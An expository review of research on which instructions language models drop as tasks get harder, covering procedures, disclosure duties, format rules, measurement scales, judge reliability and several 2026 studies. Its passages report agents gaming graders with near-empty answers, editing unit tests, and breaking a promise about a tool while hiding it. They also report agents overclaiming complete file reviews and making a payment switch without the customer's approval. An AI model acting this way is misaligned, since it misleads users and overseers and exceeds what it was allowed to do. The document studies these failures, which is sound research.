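# Which Instructions Language Models Drop First as Tasks Get Harder

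## Kinds of instruction, kinds of load, and how a loss is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, and developers train current models to follow the instructions in it. Most prompts contain several. The company that deploys a model puts standing instructions ahead of the conversation (the system prompt), and the user adds others. A model can also work as an agent, taking many steps and calling tools such as a file reader, and it may pick up more instructions from the files it opens. When a demanding task comes with many instructions, models often finish the task but fail to follow some of the instructions. Researchers know less about which instructions models drop. One suspicion is that models drop instructions about how to work, what to disclose and how to treat other instructions sooner than instructions about the result. If so, this matters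 for specifications and constitutions, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, because they contain many instructions of the first kind.

### One task and its instructions

Suppose an accountant gives an agent a folder of fifty expense files and these instructions (the example is invented):

- List every claim above the travel limit, with its amount.
- Present the list as a table, with dates written year first.
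- Open each file individually; do not run a script over the folder.
- Name in the report any file you did not read.
- If a note inside the folder contradicts these instructions, ignore the note.

The demand for a list of claims is a task-content instruction because it fixes what the result must be or contain. The table with its dates is a format rule. It also belongs with task content because it concerns the result, but the accountant could use the list without it. Opening the files one by one is a procedural instruction, which is about how the agent must do the work. Naming the unread files is a disclosure duty, an instruction to tell someone something. The line about contradictory notes is a meta-level instruction, which is about which other instructions take priority, when they apply, or what to do when they conflict.

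*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) separates process instructions, which constrain the procedure, from outcome instructions, which specify the result. In one case, an auditor tells an assistant to open each of fifty files with the reading tool and to use no scripts. The assistant agrees, then covers all fifty in a single batched call. Its summary may be correct either way, so a correct summary doesn't show that the assistant followed the procedure. Shin also surveyed about 75 benchmarks from 2022 to 2026 and concluded that none measured whether a model kept to a procedure the user had set, although the paper's comparison table lists three as doing so in part. There is therefore less evidence about procedure than about results, and it is more recent.

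The kinds overlap. Naming the unread files is a disclosure duty, but it also fixes something the report must contain. "Ask before deleting" is a procedure, but it is also a form of disclosure. Instructions of any kind can be either prohibitions or requirements. The accountant's procedural line contains both, a requirement to open every file and a prohibition on running scripts. If a study compared procedural prohibitions with content requirements, it would vary two things at once, and either could have produced the difference.

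### Load, and what makes a loss quiet

Load is whatever makes instructions harder to follow. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviewed the ways experimenters have raised it: more simultaneous instructions, a longer input, a longer answer, more turns of dialogue, or a second task alongside the main one. A harder main task also adds load, as do additional tools and tool calls for agents. In real agent work, these tend to increase together. An agent given fifty files instead of five has a longer context, more tool calls to make and a harder synthesis. If the files contain notes, those can add instructions too.

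Even experiments that vary one form of load at a time do not separate the forms completely. It is well established that compliance falls as instructions multiply, but less clear what the fall measures. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) asked models for Python code under one to six style rules. When the only rule was a limit of 79 characters per line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other rules in force, the figures were 2% and 20%. The other rules included a licence notice and a written description of every function, both of which add lines that can run over the limit. Kutomanov objects that such data cannot show how much of the decline comes from a limit of the model and how much from the task itself becoming harder. This matters for comparisons between kinds of instruction, because a new instruction may interfere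 with one kind much more than another.

A loss is quiet when an instruction goes unmet and nothing in the output reveals it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and used the record of tool calls to find runs in which an agent had not touched every file. They sorted the final reports from those runs into admissions, which disclosed the gap, omissions, which left it out, and explicit overclaims, which stated that the review was complete. Only omissions and overclaims are quiet losses, because someone who reads in an admission that the agent skipped twenty files can send it back. Disclosure duties therefore differ from other instructions, since an agent that drops the duty to name unread files also hides its failure to follow the instruction to read them.

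### Level and slope

The compliance rate for a kind of instruction is the share of opportunities on which the model followed it. Attrition is the fall in that rate as load grows. For a kind *k*, write the drop as

D(*k*) = compliance with *k* at low load − compliance with *k* at high load.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) uses a measure of the same form. Mittal gave models prompts that each contained a formatting rule and recorded how often they obeyed it. Mittal then appended trivia questions, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise, and subtracted the new compliance rate from the old.

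A level difference exists when models follow one kind of instruction less often than another at the same load. A slope difference exists when compliance with one kind falls faster than with another as load grows. The claim that models drop some instructions sooner is about slope, so a level difference does not establish it. For example, if models ignored a procedural rule half the time on both the easiest and the hardest tasks, compliance would be low, but the added load would not have reduced it.

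Even with measurements at both loads, the answer can depend on the scale. Take two kinds with invented figures:

| | Low load | High load | Loss in percentage points | Odds of compliance | Odds shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 95% | 85% | 10 | 19 to 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Kind B | 50% | 38% | 12 | 1 to 0.61 | 1.6 |

The odds are the compliance rate divided by the failure rate, so 95% compliance means odds of 95 to 5, or 19. Kind B loses more percentage points, but kind A loses far more in odds. Kind A's failures triple, from 5 in a hundred to 15, while kind B's rise by about a quarter. Percentage points are useful for counting the extra failures a deployer will see. Odds are better for comparing kinds that start from very different levels, because a rate near 100% or near zero can move only slightly in one direction. A rule that models follow 4% of the time at low load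 cannot lose more than four points, so a small drop there is not evidence of robustness.

If two kinds of instruction start at the same level of compliance and end apart, or if the kind that starts ahead finishes behind, the kind that finishes lower has lost more on any scale. These patterns are the evidence to look for. In other cases, a claimed difference in slope does not deserve much confidence unless it holds in both percentage points and odds.

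The measured loss also depends on which loads are compared. In Mittal's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the formatting rule 89% of the time with no added task, 79% with one arithmetic problem, 84% with three and 72% with five. The drop is therefore about 11, 5 or 17 points, depending on which condition counts as high load. Mittal also used only six prompts for each type of rule, so a single prompt changing from pass to fail lowers that type's compliance by 17 points.

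The unit of counting also affects the measured loss. Harada and colleagues reported both the share of individual instructions that a model followed and the share of answers that met every instruction. As writing tasks went from one instruction to ten, GPT-4o's share of fully compliant answers fell from 0.94 to 0.21, while its share of individual instructions followed fell only from 0.94 to 0.85. Most of the larger drop arises because the chance of meeting every instruction is the product of the chances of meeting each one. If a model followed each instruction 94% of the time, independently and with no attrition, it would satisfy all ten in only 54% of answers. At 85% per instruction, the figure would be 20%, close to what Harada and colleagues observed. The rate per instruction is therefore the better measure of attrition.

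### Checking by program

The practice of using a program to check whether a model followed an instruction goes back to IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its 541 prompts use 25 types of what they called verifiable instructions. Some are requirements, such as answering in at least a given number of words or wrapping the title in double angular brackets. Others are prohibitions, such as using no commas or avoiding certain words. A short deterministic program checks each type, so anyone who scores the same answers gets the same result.

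The checking programs still make mistakes. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, a plain text match records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which removes markup and the opening or closing line before checking again. The loose score accepts this email, but it can also pass an answer that exceeded a word limit, because removing a line can bring the answer under the limit. For GPT-4, the two scores differed by about two points.

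A larger gap is that the programs do not check the substance of an answer. IFBench, a later benchmark, applies the method to a broader range of rules. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that frontier models could earn full marks on it for answers with almost no substance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judge models (language models used to score another model's behaviour) rated that answer 2 out of 10, but gave the same model 9.33 when it answered the request without the added rule. The model followed the format rule but lost the content, which is the reverse of the suspected pattern.

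Such programs can also check only some kinds of instruction. Harada and colleagues acknowledge that their tests contain no conditional rules or multi-step procedures. Most of the evidence from such programs concerns instructions about the form of a text.

### Checking by judge model

Judge models can assess instructions that no simple program can, such as whether a report admits a gap. But their errors are large enough to distort measurements of how fast compliance falls as instructions are added. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers that a program had also checked. With five instructions, 81.5% of answers were fully compliant according to the judge and 57.4% according to the program. With ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%. Compliance therefore fell by 16 percentage points when measured by the judge and 36 when measured by the program.

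If the judge accepted every compliant answer, it must also have accepted about 56% of the failing ones, a share that is nearly the same at five instructions and at ten. This suggests that the judge accepted more bad answers under load because there were more of them, not because its error rate rose. A checker that accepts a fixed share *f* of failures and rejects a fixed share *r* of compliant answers will report a drop of D(*k*) × (1 − *r* − *f*), where D(*k*) is the true drop. Fixed error rates therefore shrink the measured drop, while error rates that change with load can also create an apparent drop where there is none.

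Judges newer than GPT-4o are not necessarily reliable. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no questions about whether an answer met one instruction. On the hard cases, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 56%, where guessing gives 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better. The hard set includes only cases on which a panel of four judges had disagreed; on the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 85%, but it had also helped produce the reference labels, which probably inflated its score.

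Two of their other results matter more for comparing kinds of instruction. When three judges scored the same set of answers from one model, the totals ranged from 55% to 80%. Making the judges take one instruction at a time and write out their reasoning narrowed the range to 62% to 74%. Accuracy also varied with the type of instruction, with GPT-4o right 79% of the time about tone but 61% about ordering. A judge with such uneven accuracy could make two kinds of instruction appear to decay at different rates when they actually decay at the same rate.

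Long records also make the judge's job harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge models with human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed with the humans in 85% to 96.5% of cases on whether an agent had read the right files, but in only 68.5% to 72% on whether it had met the task's requirements, which meant following every action through a long log. Kutomanov raises a similar worry about SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations. Its judge wrongly rejects 11.5% of correct answers, which is about as large as the decline the benchmark reports for a single instruction. The published data do not show whether that error grows as the conversation gets longer.

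### Checking by tool log

The best evidence of whether a model followed a procedural instruction is usually the log of tool calls, which the software around the model records regardless of what the model writes about itself. Shin found that the text alone reveals little about compliance. Nine people read only the written output of 29 matched pairs of sessions, and their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Judge models restricted to the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, while a program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time. The raters were not experts and the models were already old by 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over. The gap arises because a sentence claiming that the agent opened every file reads the same whether or not it did, and that will still be true with other raters and newer models.

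Logs are also incomplete evidence. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched once a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool result, a deliberately generous standard. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Some agents hand work to subagents, whose records the software stores separately, and a checker that overlooks those records will wrongly report that an agent skipped files its subagent read. Other procedures can be followed without a tool call. In Shin's example, a physician tells an assistant to work through a differential diagnosis before concluding, and the assistant can weigh the alternatives without using any tool.

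A log also cannot show whether the agent admitted to missing files. Smyth and colleagues therefore gave a judge model the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had missed, and asked it to classify what the report claimed. Checking whether an agent met a disclosure duty usually requires both a log, to establish what there was to disclose, and a reader, to decide whether the agent disclosed it.

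As a result, researchers tend to check format rules with programs, procedures with logs, and disclosure with judges. Suppose that load lowers true compliance with two kinds of instruction by the same 36 points, but an exact program scores the first and a judge as lenient as Harada's scores the second. The measured drops will be 36 and 16 points, and a reader who takes them at face value will wrongly conclude that compliance with the first kind falls faster as load increases.

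## The case that instructions the task score does not check are dropped first

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. On a coding task, the grader may be a set of tests the finished program must pass. On a customer-service task, it may compare the final state of a database with an answer key. Most public benchmarks score agents similarly. Following an instruction about the result therefore affects the score, while following one that doesn't change the result usually does not. One explanation of why models drop instructions is that training does little to reinforce following the unscored ones, so models drop those first when a task becomes demanding.

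### How a score for results could wear away a procedure

Suppose one agent opens the accountant's fifty expense files one at a time, as instructed, while another opens them all in a single batched call. If both produce the same correct list, a grader that checks only the list gives both full marks, so training doesn't favour the agent that followed the instruction.

Training may even favour disobeying the instruction to open files one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each tool call has a 1% chance of an error that spoils the list. An agent that opens files one at a time succeeds 95% of the time with five files and 61% of the time with fifty. An agent that makes one batched call succeeds 99% of the time with either folder. Obeying the instruction therefore lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points on the small folder and 38 on the large one. Limits on time or the number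 of steps would widen the gap.

This explanation predicts that as load grows, compliance with an unscored procedure will fall faster than compliance with instructions the grader checks, because following the procedure gets harder while the reward for it stays at zero. The prediction depends on whether the grader checks an instruction, and only indirectly on whether the instruction concerns procedure or content. Models should keep following a procedure that is checked even as they neglect a content rule that isn't. In practice, models would drop procedures most because graders mostly look at results.

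### Evidence that models learn to follow the grader

A model could learn this neglect as a habit, without representing the grader. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same way as one that aims for what the developer intends.

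In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each further on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, beliefs about the grader are affecting the code. The documents gave the two parties opposite preferences because, in preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it.

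Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these alternatives to the grader against each other, further training had comparatively little effect on which one the model sided with.

One evaluation tests a procedural prohibition. The model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task. When the documents had described a grader that rewards task completion and a leadership that wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs. With the preferences reversed, it did so in 9%. An early checkpoint broke the promise in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. The belief about the grader therefore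 multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, then made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user.

The research group Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks, using unit tests to judge their solutions but not supervising how they reached them. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to one coding-style choice. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the retrained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points in the retrained Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

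These experiments make the mechanism credible, but they varied the amount of training rather than the load on the model, and most of the tasks were short. The upward trend was also smaller and less consistent on multi-step programming exercises, which most resemble the work in which agents drop instructions, although the implanted beliefs may have come up less often there. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, without the safety training that a released model receives. The 9% figure matters as much as the 87%, because the same late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty.

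### Five procedures and six models

Shin tested procedural instructions directly, with a benchmark called BS-Bench that scores the tool log. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates describe models that developers have since replaced. Compliance depended enormously on the procedure:

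| Procedure | Mean compliance | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources singly, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% | 0–100% |
| Read a file, report on it, then go on to the next | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

Shin reports 900 sessions for all five procedures in one place and for only three of them in another, so it is uncertain how many sessions each mean is based on. The differences between the means are too large for this to matter much.

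Shin attributes the order in which models drop instructions to what training rewards. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the one with a recorded reason, but they cannot see whether the model opened the files one by one. The masking task fits this explanation well because models skipped the masking in 96% of sessions even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut.

The explanation is still an inference, because Shin did not measure what the training of any of these models had rewarded. The instruction to record a reason also fits the group poorly, because it requires text that the reader will see and so is at least partly an instruction about content. Models may have followed it 97% of the time only because they follow instructions about content more often than instructions about tools and order. The 20% in the middle of the table is an average across six models, of which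 Claude Sonnet 4 followed that procedure every time and the other five averaged 4%. Something specific to each model must matter too, since all six had gone through some form of preference training.

### Whether the prompt stated the procedure

The 0% for reading files individually is the hardest figure to interpret. It comes from a default condition whose wording Shin gives as "check these files". The paper does not print the full prompts, so it is unclear whether the default sessions also included the instruction to open each file individually. If they did not, models that read the files in a batch broke no instruction, and the 0% shows only which method they choose when nobody specifies one. However, Shin reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten default sessions before bypassing it, which suggests that the prompt did contain one.

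The other conditions of the same experiment add to the doubt. Each cell gives the compliance rate over ten sessions with a fifty-file folder:

| Model | "Check these files" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 60% | 70% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
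| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 48% | 0% |

Average compliance rose from 0% to 75% when the prompt mentioned a deadline, even though a deadline is a reason to hurry. The four prompts may not have stated the procedure equally clearly. The increase would make sense if the deadline prompts spelled out the procedure and the default prompt did not.

The last column is firmer evidence because its wording explicitly forbids the shortcut. Four models complied at rates of 90% or more, but Llama complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did, which is a serious failure. Still, the four models' compliance is hard to reconcile with Shin's claim that the gap is structural and holds for every model. A single correction during the session also brought full compliance in all 30 default sessions in which Shin tried it. Neither the explicit wording nor the correction changed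 what training had rewarded, so training had at most left these models with a weak default that a clear instruction often overrode.

Shin also removed the batch tool, and compliance rose from 0% to an average of about 75% across three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, and Llama reached 24%. The experiment confirms that the available tools shape the choice of method. It is weaker evidence about obedience, because an agent without a batch tool has to open files one at a time whether or not it was told to.

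### What the theorem proves

Alongside the experiments, Shin presents a theorem that is meant to make the gap inevitable. Call the model's text *y* and its behaviour, meaning the tool calls it makes, *b*. The training reward R depends only on *y*, while the user's benefit U depends on *b*. A policy is a model's overall way of responding. Assume that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Then for any policy π\* that earns the highest possible reward, there is another policy π† for which

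R(π†) = R(π\*) and U(π†) > U(π\*).

If we keep everything that π\* writes but replace its behaviour with the behaviour the user prefers, the reward stays the same, because it doesn't depend on behaviour, and the user is better off.

This shows that when the reward depends only on text, an agent that did what it wrote gets the same reward as one that wrote the same text but did not act on it, not that training favors the disobedient agent. A model that already tended to obey when training began would face no pressure to stop.

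The last step of Shin's proof gets from the tie to an inevitable gap by adding the premise that training favours whichever behaviour takes the least effort. This premise serves the same purpose as the invented 1% slip in the example of the fifty files. It is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about training that the experiments do not test. The theorem also assumes that behaviour varies for a given text under every reward-maximising policy, which rules out a model that always does what it writes.

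A reward based only on text fits older training on human preferences better than it fits agents whose graders run tests or inspect a database. But these graders also give equal scores to two procedures that lead to the same tested result. The theorem does not include load, so even a sound proof of inevitability would not show whether compliance falls as the number of files grows.

### Broken rules inside successful runs

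If scores miss violations of procedural instructions, many runs with full marks should contain them, and several groups have checked. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records every action an agent takes and has a judge model go through a checklist, so it catches rules broken along the way even when the outcome looks right. It appeared some months before Shin's paper, which weakens the claim that nobody had yet measured process.

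Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, rescored runs on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent receives a written policy, but the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. Cao's group used GPT-5 to check whether the agent obeyed the policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, made claims that matched its actions, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They call a run that passes the benchmark but fails any of these six checks a corrupt success.

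| Model and domain | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation | Share of successes that hid a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 looked better than Kimi-K2-Thinking at retail tasks until the violations counted, and then it looked worse.

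One of the airline runs, by Kimi-K2-Thinking, shows how a broken rule can escape the score:

1. A customer asks to replace a one-stop flight from Las Vegas to Houston with a nonstop one. The agent discusses the wrong booking until the customer corrects it at turn 25.
2. The agent finds two nonstop flights, and the customer chooses the one at $146 per passenger.
3. The agent summarises the change. The customer asks for the refund to go to a travel certificate and confirms.
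4. The agent submits the change with the certificate. The booking system returns an error, because it does not accept certificates for changes to a reservation.
5. The agent submits the change again with the customer's gift card, without asking. The system accepts it and refunds $414 to the card.
6. The agent reports that the change succeeded and that the refund went to the gift card.

Policy required the customer's explicit confirmation before a financial action, so step 5 broke a procedural rule. The run still earned full marks because the answer key happened to specify the gift card. If the agent had asked and the customer had agreed, the database would have ended in the same state and the run would have earned the same score, which is an example of the tie in the theorem. The agent named the gift card afterwards, so the customer could have noticed, but only after the money had moved.

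The rejected payment is a more obvious cause of the unapproved switch than the length of the conversation, which ran to 47 turns. Kimi-K2-Thinking made the same switch at turn 26 of a shorter conversation, after the same error message.

The range of 27% to 78% overstates how often agents broke procedural rules, because it also counts wrong prices, invented policies and unanswered questions. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and upheld 124. Actions that broke the policy appear in 13 of the 32 cases for GPT-5, 14 of the 36 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 23 of the 63 for Mistral-Large-3, or roughly 11%, 15% and 28% of each model's successful airline runs. A few other violations came from the benchmark itself. In one, the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking.

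A deeper problem with using these cases to support the reward explanation is that selecting successful runs removes the violations the score detects and keeps those it does not. Across all airline runs, successful or not, the judge found an action against policy in 16% of GPT-5's runs, 23% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 64% of Mistral-Large-3's. All three rates are higher than those for successful runs alone, probably because many forbidden actions, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline does not allow customers to cancel, alter the database and make the run fail. A collection of corrupt successes will therefore consist of unscored violations even if the model breaks scored and unscored rules equally often.

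The same caution applies to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's system prompt and check the record of a run against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score in 58 runs on a successor benchmark, tau²-bench, but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. The figure is dated, since the model is from 2024, and a single rule accounts for much of it. That rule forbade the agent to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call. Claude broke it in 128 of 140 runs, which produced 449 of its 723 recorded violations. GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times and o4-mini never did.

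Some other violations were more serious. o4-mini changed accounts without a required identity check seven times, and the other two models never did. Other violations are debatable. In one airline run, AgentPex penalized Claude for not looking up two bookings again after cancelling them, but that step came from a plan AgentPex had generated for the task.

Sharma and colleagues also scored several families of rules across all runs, which avoids the selection problem. On a scale of 0 to 100, all three models scored 98 or 99 for using tool arguments that the conversation supported. They scored 64 to 67 for rules about their messages and 59 to 81 for rules about the order of steps. This pattern fits the reward explanation, since a wrong booking number usually spoils the result and an extra sentence to the customer does not. But the families differ in size, and an agent has more chances to break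 a rule when there are more of them. The airline prompt alone yielded 68 rules about messages and 36 about order.

### What happened on harder tasks

All of these are differences in level. Shin's main experiment used fifty files in every condition, and the default rate of 0% had no room to fall. The nearest thing to a comparison across loads comes from the two domains of tau-bench. All three of the models that Cao and colleagues tested did worse on airline tasks than on retail tasks, although the airline conversations were no longer. If the airline domain counts as the heavier load, the changes in task success and in policy compliance are:

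| Model | Task success, retail to airline | Odds of success shrink by a factor of | Runs with no action against policy, retail to airline | Odds of compliance shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% to 60% | 2.5 | 91% to 84% | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% to 48% | 1.7 | 73% to 77% | none (compliance rose) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% to 40% | 3.2 | 50% to 36% | 1.8 |

Task success fell further than policy compliance for every model, in both percentage points and odds, which is the opposite of what the reward explanation predicts. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in telecom, the hardest of their three domains, where agents planned badly but could still score well on other kinds of rule. Rule-keeping and task success also tended to go together in their data. The average score for rules about messages was 70 in runs that succeeded and 57 in runs that failed.

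The comparison is crude because the domains have different policies and the two columns are not independent, since a broken rule can itself make a task fail. It cannot refute the reward explanation. Large differences in compliance levels still support that explanation, but no measurement shows compliance with an unscored instruction falling faster than compliance with a scored one.

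## The case that a rule's form or timing decides: prohibitions, requirements and end-of-task duties

Models may also drop a rule because of its form (whether it forbids or requires something) or its timing (when the model has to act on it), regardless of what training rewarded. Two papers from spring 2026 tested these ideas, and their results seem to conflict. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, concluded that models stop obeying prohibitions as a conversation grows longer but keep meeting requirements. A month earlier, Mittal had concluded that load barely affects compliance with prohibitions and that models most often drop requirements they have to meet at the end of a response. Both papers scored format rules with programs, so lenient judge models cannot explain the disagreement.

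### Eight rules in a long debugging session

In Gamage's experiment, the model plays an assistant to a software team whose web application keeps losing its connection to a cache. At turn 2 the user tells it to open a policy file and acknowledge the rules there. Three of the eight rules require the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with the tag AUDIT-OK. The other five prohibit bullet points, code blocks, headings, the first person and the word "however". The user makes a few specific requests, then asks the assistant to continue. Near the end the user asks for a detailed write-up of the incident, and a program checks the write-up against all eight rules.

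The write-up came at one of six depths, from turn 5 to turn 25, and there were 4,416 trials across 12 models. The headline result comes from Mistral Large 3, which obeyed the bullet-point ban in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, and included the incident number every time. Only four models have results for each rule. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, kept all eight rules almost perfectly at every depth. For the other three, compliance changed as follows between turn 5 and turn 25, with 30 trials behind each figure:

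| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| End with the tag AUDIT-OK | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
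| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

The bans on bullet points and code blocks account for most of the decline. Mistral's compliance with its five prohibitions fell by a combined 116 percentage points, 100 of them from these two bans. In Qwen, the bullet ban accounts for 50 of the 64 points lost. Compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and "however" never fell below 87% in any of the four models at any depth. Mistral's code-block ban is better evidence of a slope difference than the bullet ban in the headline, because compliance with the code-block ban and the incident-number rule both started at 100%, and compliance with the ban fell to 53%.

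The requirements are uneven too. Qwen ended its write-up with the AUDIT-OK tag in 17% to 47% of trials, depending on depth and whether the trial included extra tool descriptions. By turn 25, its average compliance in the table is 79% for prohibitions and 78% for requirements. Nemotron neglected all three requirements at first but then improved, so its compliance was higher for prohibitions at the start and for requirements by the end. The slopes therefore differ on any scale, but mainly because compliance with the requirements rose.

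Gamage's most striking statistic, a p-value below 10⁻³³ for Mistral, comes from a test of whether prohibitions fail more often than requirements at the same depth. The slope test measures whether that gap widens with each turn, and for Mistral it gives p = 0.040. Nemotron's slope result is much stronger, at p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, but this is partly because its compliance with requirements rose. Qwen's slope could not be estimated reliably because, with the extra tool descriptions, its compliance with the bullet ban was already down to 10% at turn 5.

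Even these p-values probably overstate the evidence. Every trial used the same incident, the same script and the most repeatable output setting, so the thirty trials are closer to reruns of one conversation than to independent conversations. They also tested only three requirements and five prohibitions, which is a small sample for a claim about kinds of rule.

For the other eight models, Gamage reports only the share of write-ups that broke at least one rule. Without the extra tool descriptions, that share rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B, stayed at 100% in GPT-4o-mini and showed no clear trend in GPT-4.1. These totals combine prohibitions and requirements, so they cannot show which kind the models broke.

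The bullet ban may simply be a harder rule than the incident number, the rule Gamage compared it with. Gamage labelled both "hard" on a scale of easy, medium and hard, but the labels are judgements, and by turn 5 Mistral was already at 100% on the incident number and 73% on the bullet ban. The model would probably have included an incident number anyway, because incident reports usually carry one. The ban forbids something the model would probably have written, since technical write-ups usually contain bullet points.

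The length of the write-up may also matter, and Gamage acknowledges that the scores do not correct for it. A model can break a prohibition on any line, but it can meet a requirement to include a number with a single line. Suppose, with invented figures, that each line independently has a 2% chance of being a bullet point. A 20-line write-up would then have no bullets 67% of the time and an 80-line write-up 20% of the time, even though the model's tendency to use bullets has not changed. After twenty more turns of investigation, the model has more to write up, so longer answers could explain some of the measured decline.

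### Diluted attention and self-reinforcement

The first of two mechanisms Gamage discusses is diluted attention. A language model produces each new token (a word or part of a word) by drawing on a weighted mix of the earlier tokens, and within each attention unit the weights add up to one. The policy file enters the conversation at turn 2. By turn 25, much more text shares that total weight, so the rules may receive less of it. But all eight rules are in the same file, so if dilution were the only cause, models should stop following the requirements and prohibitions together.

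Self-reinforcement could explain why models follow requirements for longer than prohibitions. When a model begins a response with "STATUS:", that response stays in the context and works as an example for the next one. A response without bullet points gives no such example, because nothing in it points to the ban. If the model does use bullets, that response becomes an example of the wrong behaviour. The conference abstract of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* presents self-reinforcement as fact, but according to the full text, the experiment cannot separate it from dilution.

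Gamage still favours dilution as the main cause of the decline, arguing that if self-reinforcement fully explained why requirements survive, compliance with them would be high from turn 5. But compliance need not be high that early, because an effect that builds up from examples should start weak and grow, as Nemotron's compliance did.

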